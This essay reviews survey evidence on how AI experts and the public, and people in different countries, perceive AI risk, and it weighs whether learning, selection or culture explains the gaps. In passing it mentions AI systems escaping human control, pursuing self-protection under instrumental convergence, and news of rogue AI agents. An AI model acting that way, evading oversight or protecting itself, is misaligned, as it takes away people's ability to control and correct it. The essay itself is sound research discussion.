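A multiple-choice test can't distinguish someone who has read a few articles from someone who builds AI systems. The best evidence for comparing experts with the public is a pair of surveys from 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences.

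| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

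Experts and the public worry almost equally about wrong information and bias, which are technical faults that opacity makes harder to catch. If the public worried because it didn't understand the technology, the gap between the two groups should be widest for these faults, so the first row alone doesn't show that knowledge reduces worry. Experts are much calmer about jobs and human relationships, but someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how employers or families will respond to them.

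Experts are sometimes more pessimistic than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Despite their enthusiasm for AI, 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much, as did about six in ten adults.

Experts and the public may be thinking of different things when they answer a general question about AI. In introducing an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, the podcaster Robert Wiblin says experts imagine empowerment and efficiency, while people outside the industry worry about things like children losing their curiosity and critical thinking.

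Experts and the public also weigh risks differently. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate 71 scenarios, in fields from healthcare to warfare. *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. The researchers also calculated how these ratings combined into an overall verdict. The public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, while experts gave it about a third.

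Suppose the public and the experts both give a scenario 6 points for risk and 3 for benefit. The public's verdict would be 3 − 6/2 = 0, and the experts' would be 3 − 6/3 = 1, because the experts give risk less weight. They agree about how risky the scenario is, but only the experts welcome it. Teaching the public more about AI might change its estimate of the risk, but technical knowledge doesn't settle how much a given risk should count, either for the public or for experts.

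### Knowledge, money or selection

Even where experts see less risk, knowledge may not be the reason. Three-quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected to benefit from AI personally, and many earn their living from it. People who found AI alarming may also have chosen other careers.

AI experts' views differ by where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those employed by companies. Both groups know the technology, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Company staff may be reluctant to think badly of their employers, or they may have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't. People who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities.

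The gap between men and women is bigger. Among McClain and colleagues' experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, so people can know the field well and still view it very differently. The combined figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. If half had been women, about 50% of experts would have been positive, still far above the public's 17%. The shortage of women in the sample therefore explains only about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

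To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to question students before their first AI course and again years later, which none of these surveys did. If the students became calmer as they learned, knowledge would be a plausible reason that people who know more worry less. If the worried students dropped out and the rest never changed their minds, selection would be a plausible reason instead.

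### Why some experts worry more than others

Selection can also work in the other direction, since some people study AI safety because AI worries them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students about their beliefs and how well they knew certain ideas. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

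One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain other aims, such as protecting itself. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most respondents had never come across these terms or had only heard of them (63% for the first and 58% for the second). Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

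The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning. So worry may rise or fall with knowledge, depending on which part of the subject a person knows.

Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risk because they haven't met the arguments for it. The evidence for this is thin. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and safety researchers alone could account for most of it. There were only about ten of them, but they agreed with the claim far less than everyone else (1.57 against about 3.3 on a 5-point scale). If they also scored two points higher for familiarity, on a 0-to-4 scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among safety researchers or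 among everyone else.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was an argument for taking AI risk seriously by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention the risk. Respondents' views hardly changed, whichever passage they read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle to taking the risk seriously, Russell's passage should have had more effect. But people learn little from a short passage, and only 87 reached the final part of the survey, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

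About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. A far larger survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, is a better guide to how common worry is among experts. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also largely shared the public's view that AI is opaque. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of AI in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

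All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and opinion inside the industry may have changed since. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. Their concern is hard to attribute to ignorance, or to simple financial interest, since many of them would presumably profit from faster progress. But the signatories chose to sign, so their number can't show how common the concern is among their colleagues.

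### Can a layperson borrow an expert's worry?

*The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton's fear shows that unease is not always a product of ignorance, though LeCun understands these systems equally well and is calm. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates are almost 100 percentage points apart, so at least one of them is wrong by about 50 points or more, and expertise does not guarantee accuracy here.

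None of this shows that a layperson's unease is well founded. If someone worries about AI because of a film, Hinton's reasons don't justify that worry, even though Hinton shares it. They could justify it only if the person worried because Hinton does. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on an expert in this way can be rational. People can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence themselves, if they have good reason to think that someone else has it. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer on this basis.

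Deciding whom to trust is harder when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), suggested that novices consider evidence such as each expert's track record, interests and support from other experts. This evidence is of limited help with AI catastrophe. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. A company head who warns about his product may be speaking against his interest, or advertising how powerful the product is. Goldman also pointed out that the number of experts who share a view matters little if they merely repeat each other. Ten researchers who all got their level of worry from the same teacher may provide little more evidence than the teacher alone.

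But a layperson doesn't have to decide which experts are right before being cautious. Suppose she trusts ten experts equally, and nine put the chance of disaster at zero while one puts it at 20%. The average is 2%. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, caution is justified when the chance is above 1%, so she has reason to be careful. By the same arithmetic, a single crank could scare her away from almost anything, so she needs some reason to count the tenth person as an expert.

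Someone who bases her unease on expert opinion also has to worry about the same thing the experts worry about. Hinton's fear of future systems escaping human control is no reason to refuse a program that checks moles for cancer. And if the experts she relies on examined new evidence and relaxed, she would have to relax too for her unease to track the risk. If she would look for a different expert to quote instead, her unease doesn't depend on what experts think.

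## Does variation between cultures show that the unease is cultural?

Experts who know the same facts about AI disagree about its danger, and so do people in different countries who use similar systems. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Only Italy matched that share, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and in South Korea it was 16%. The systems are equally opaque in South Korea and the United States, so something else must explain the gap. It might be culture, or it might be differences in how AI is likely to affect people in each country.

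### Gallup's "worried West"

Gallup and Microsoft have since interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in Western countries.

Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. Many objected to choosing between "hopeful" and "worried" because they felt both, so Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. It explained AI through examples such as writing text and creating images, because an abstract definition had confused people. It asked about attitudes only among people who had heard of AI. In Malawi, 12% of adults had, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), so the country's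 result comes from roughly 120 people.

Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that, on average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Negative feelings prevailed only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* reports how many people were worried in the seven rich Western countries that Gallup surveyed: 74% in the United States, 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in the UK, 61% in New Zealand, 60% in Ireland and 57% in Malta. These were the six highest shares and the eighth highest among all the countries surveyed. Only 36% of Americans expected AI to help people in their country, compared with 93% of people in China.

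*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because these countries also use AI a lot. But seven countries are a small sample of the West. English is the main language in five of them and an official language in Malta, and Diego-Rosell told Gault that he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) describes an Ipsos poll of 30 countries in which people in English-speaking countries were more nervous about AI than people in the largest EU economies.

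YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a similar divide among people aged 18 to 29. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 40–49% worried about what AI would do to their careers, compared with 23–38% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. So the unusual worry may be more a feature of English-speaking countries than of the West, although Italy's high ranking in Pew's survey doesn't fit that pattern either.

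Heavy use doesn't seem to cause the worry. In almost every country, the people who used AI most were the least worried. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. If every American had been only as worried as the daily users, the country would still have ranked first for worry. Differences in use don't explain the differences between countries either. Singapore and Vietnam are both optimistic, but about 46% of people in Singapore use AI every day and 12% in Vietnam, compared with 23% in the United States.

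Education shows a similar reversal. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, reports stronger aversion to AI in countries with high levels of education and internet use. But Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports more concern among people who have less education and those who go online less often.

The two studies measured different attitudes, but both patterns could hold even with a single measure. Suppose 80% of people in one country are often online, and 60% of them worry, compared with 70% of everyone else. In a second country, 20% are often online, and 20% of them worry, compared with 30% of everyone else. In each country, the share who worry is 10 points lower among people who are often online. Yet 62% of people worry in the first country and 28% in the second, because something else worries people in the first country whether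 or not they go online.

### Fear of AI judges and doctors

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. Everyone watched the same one-minute video about AI, then rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

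India's results depend heavily on the question asked. Indians were among the most fearful people in this study, but in Pew's survey only 19% were more concerned than excited, one of the lowest shares. People may welcome AI on their phones but fear its use in court. People in different countries may also use a 100-point scale differently.

To check whether chance could explain the differences between countries, Dong and colleagues compared them with 20 made-up countries, each consisting of 500 answers per occupation drawn at random from the whole survey. Depending on the occupation, the variance in average fear was between 13.2 and 37.1 across the real countries and between 1.0 and 4.2 across the made-up ones.

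The differences between countries are therefore real but small compared with the differences between individuals, so nationality alone is a poor predictor of how afraid a person is. The real countries' averages have a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points. An average of 500 random answers has one five-hundredth of the variance of a single answer, so the made-up countries imply a standard deviation of between 22 and 46 points for individuals.

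Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI in a job when they thought AI lacked the human qualities the job needs. Participants rated how far each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have them. Each trait on which they thought AI could meet the job's requirement was associated with about one point less fear. The number of such traits explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear between individuals, but 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and occupations. The 40% fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for some occupations causing more fear than others, and the relationship didn't hold as expected in China, Japan or Turkey.

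Even where it holds, it doesn't show whether the fear matches the risk. An unfair judge sends the wrong people to prison, so anyone who doubts that AI can be fair is responding to a possible harm. A care worker's lack of warmth is less clearly harmful, because the worker may still give the right medicine at the right time.

### Religion and individualism

In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (2023), Yam, Tan and colleagues suggest that Asian traditions make machines easier to accept. More than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, and in Shinto, divinity lives in all parts of nature, including seas and mountains. A robot can therefore be seen as one more thing with a spirit. Medieval Christians, by contrast, ranked humans above animals, plants and rocks, and below only the angels and God. Yam and colleagues think this tradition still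 leads Western people to see a clever machine as an outsider and a rival.

They offer this as a framework for research and acknowledge that studies comparing East and West have had conflicting results. Li and others found in 2010 that people in the East reacted more positively to machines, while Bartneck and others had found the opposite in 2007. The 20 countries in Dong and colleagues' ranking don't divide neatly by religion either. Turkey and Saudi Arabia are both overwhelmingly Muslim but are at opposite ends of the ranking.

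Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between fear and how religious a country is. But that doesn't test the effect of believing that objects have spirits, since people can be very religious without believing this. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* describes a rapid rise in trust in AI in Japan. Shinto might help explain why trust was high to begin with, but such an old tradition doesn't easily explain a recent rise.

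*AI and culture*, a review article, proposes that people in individualist cultures are more likely to see AI as external to themselves and a threat to their uniqueness. Dong and colleagues tested individualism and several other standard measures of culture, and none correlated significantly with fear for any of the six occupations. However, with only 20 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.44 or larger to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

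A study by Folk, Wu and Heine more directly supports a cultural cause. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports the study's finding that East Asians expected to enjoy conversations with chatbots more than Westerners did. The difference was linked to how readily people saw human qualities in chatbots, which is roughly what Yam and colleagues would predict. But the study covered only a few cultural groups, and people can enjoy a chatbot's company without thinking it safe.

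### Films, headlines and the black box story

The evidence that science fiction causes the differences is weaker. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) sorted what people in eight countries said about AI in their own words. In each country, between 19% and 38% of responses were "futuristic", a category that included mentions of *The Terminator* and Skynet, the film's murderous computer system. But the category also included words such as "advanced", so the percentages don't show how often people thought of films. Someone who already fears AI may also mention *The Terminator* because it is a handy way to describe the fear.

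Hollywood films reach audiences in Seoul and Shanghai too, so exposure to them can't easily explain why Americans worry more. Local stories might explain it, since Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly android who saves lives. To test this, researchers would need to measure which stories people know and compare the unease of people in the same country who know different ones.

News coverage is another possible explanation. Gault points out that company insiders have spent months telling Americans that AI could end all life on Earth. Edward Lim, who directs a start-up programme in Vietnam, told Cave that concern was rising in Singapore as news of rogue AI agents spread. Coverage may have this effect, but the divide between regions predates the news of 2026. Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, against 25% of Southeast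 Asians and 11% of East Asians.

The "black box" story may itself add to the unease. People who keep hearing that even the makers of AI don't understand it may become warier than people who use the same systems and never hear this. No cross-country survey has tested this idea, and confirming it would not show that the unease is unfounded, because the story is largely correct. The story would mislead people only if they concluded from it that an opaque system must be dangerous or that nobody can test one.

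### Jobs, governments and money

The risk itself may also differ between countries. Lim says that skilled workers in Vietnam are still cheap enough to compete with AI agents. If so, Vietnamese workers have less reason to fear for their jobs, and their calm may be sensible. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports a stronger preference for AI in countries with low unemployment, where losing a job to a machine would presumably do less damage.

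The harms people fear also vary by country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that job loss is the leading concern in India and South Africa, while people in Japan most fear system failure. The article links this fear to Japan's heavy reliance on smart technologies. If so, the fear would track a real difference in exposure, but it is easy to find a local reason for almost any answer after seeing the results.

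Trust in government may matter more. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country in the survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Booth reports that nervousness about AI appears to go with low trust of this kind. If a government is bad at regulating AI, its citizens are right to be more worried. But people who distrust institutions in general might report both low trust and nervousness, however well their government regulates AI.

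Diego-Rosell makes a similar suggestion about Egypt and Palestine. He told Gault that where people already live with a lot of stress, some of that stress may shape how they react to AI. If so, some of the fear of AI recorded in the survey would actually be fear of war.

The evidence conflicts on whether people in richer countries are more pessimistic about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* reports that in Ipsos polling, people in every country with a GDP per head below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in richer countries were more pessimistic, though Singapore was an exception. But Crónica lists Afghanistan, Malawi and Bangladesh among the least optimistic countries in the Gallup survey, and Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between fear and GDP. The result may depend on how many very poor countries a survey includes.

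### If they had grown up elsewhere

Suppose an American who fears opaque AI learns how few South Koreans share her concern. She realises that she would probably be calm too if she had grown up in Seoul, and wonders whether her fear is unfounded.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar worry in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Most philosophers who had studied at Oxford, as he had, accepted it too, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen thought he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because the two groups knew the same arguments, so he couldn't assume he accepted the distinction because he had better reasons.

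The American's case may be different, because she and the Koreans may not face the same danger. A driver in Minneapolis who fears icy roads wouldn't fear them if she had grown up in Singapore, but her fear is still sound, because Minneapolis has icy roads. Likewise, a clerk has more to fear in a country where firms can easily replace her with a program than in one where the law protects her job.

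The argument is stronger for a danger that everyone would share. If an AI system escaped human control and threatened humanity, Koreans would be in as much danger as Americans. If Koreans and Americans gave different estimates of the chance of this, at least one estimate would be wrong. The difference wouldn't show which one, because a calm Korean might be frightened if she had grown up in the United States, so upbringing would be as much a reason to doubt her calm as to doubt an American's fear.

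Polls such as Pew's don't show that the countries disagree about the danger, because people who say they are more concerned than excited may see the same risks as everyone else but expect fewer benefits.

Roger White thinks that much of the trouble in cases like Cohen's comes from the disagreement itself. On that view, the American should ask whether Koreans are as well placed as she is to judge the risk. If they are, she may have to move towards their estimate. But if she puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and they put it at 2%, moving halfway would leave her at 6%, which might still justify caution if the disaster would be bad enough.

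Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning where a belief came from should reduce a person's confidence only as far as it gives her good reason, independent of that belief, to think she is mistaken. If the American learned that her fear came entirely from a film, she would have such a reason, and she should then believe only what the rest of her evidence supports.

An American who is uneasy about AI might learn that she would have been calm in Seoul. That alone doesn't show that her unease is mistaken. If she set aside everything she believes about AI to judge the matter independently, she would have no idea whether Americans or Koreans were more likely to be right, and that is not a good reason to think she is wrong.

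### What would separate culture from circumstances?

Researchers could help separate culture from circumstances by asking South Koreans about AI before they move to the United States and again several years later. If their unease stayed low while they worked in American jobs and lived under American laws, culture would be the better explanation of the gap between the two countries. If it rose, circumstances would be more plausible, though American news could also have raised it. People who emigrate may be unusually open to new things, so it would help to compare them with people who applied to move and couldn't.

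Experiments could separate people's baseline unease from how much it rises with risk. In each country, researchers could tell some people that a medical program misses 1% of tumours and others that it misses 10%. If countries differed only in *a*, the unease people bring to any machine, average unease would vary by country, but the higher miss rate would raise it by the same amount in each.

None of these cross-country surveys separates attitudes toward opacity from attitudes toward AI in general. Gallup measured awareness, use, emotions, expected impact, and trust in the accuracy of AI output. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* describes another multi-year series, which covers understanding of AI, trust, excitement, concern, and whether people want companies to disclose that a product uses AI, a step that addresses only secrecy.

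Dong and colleagues' eight traits didn't include the ability to explain a decision. People feared AI judges more than those traits predicted, so something else about AI in court must worry them. It could be that a network can't explain its decisions, or that judges can send people to prison.

While developing its questions, Gallup interviewed a man in South Africa who thought AI might kill people because "if it knows how we think, it knows our weaknesses." In a poll, his answer would look the same as that of someone who feared AI because nobody knows how *it* thinks.

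To test whether culture affects unease about opacity in particular, researchers could describe the same program, with the same error rate, to people in several countries. They would tell half the people in each country that engineers can trace every decision, and the other half that nobody can. Suppose average fear in the United States was 60 for the traceable version and 70 for the opaque one, while in Japan it was 40 and 50. Americans would be 20 points more afraid of the program, but opacity would add 10 points in both countries. Existing surveys can detect a difference like the 20-point gap between countries, but not the 10 points that opacity adds.
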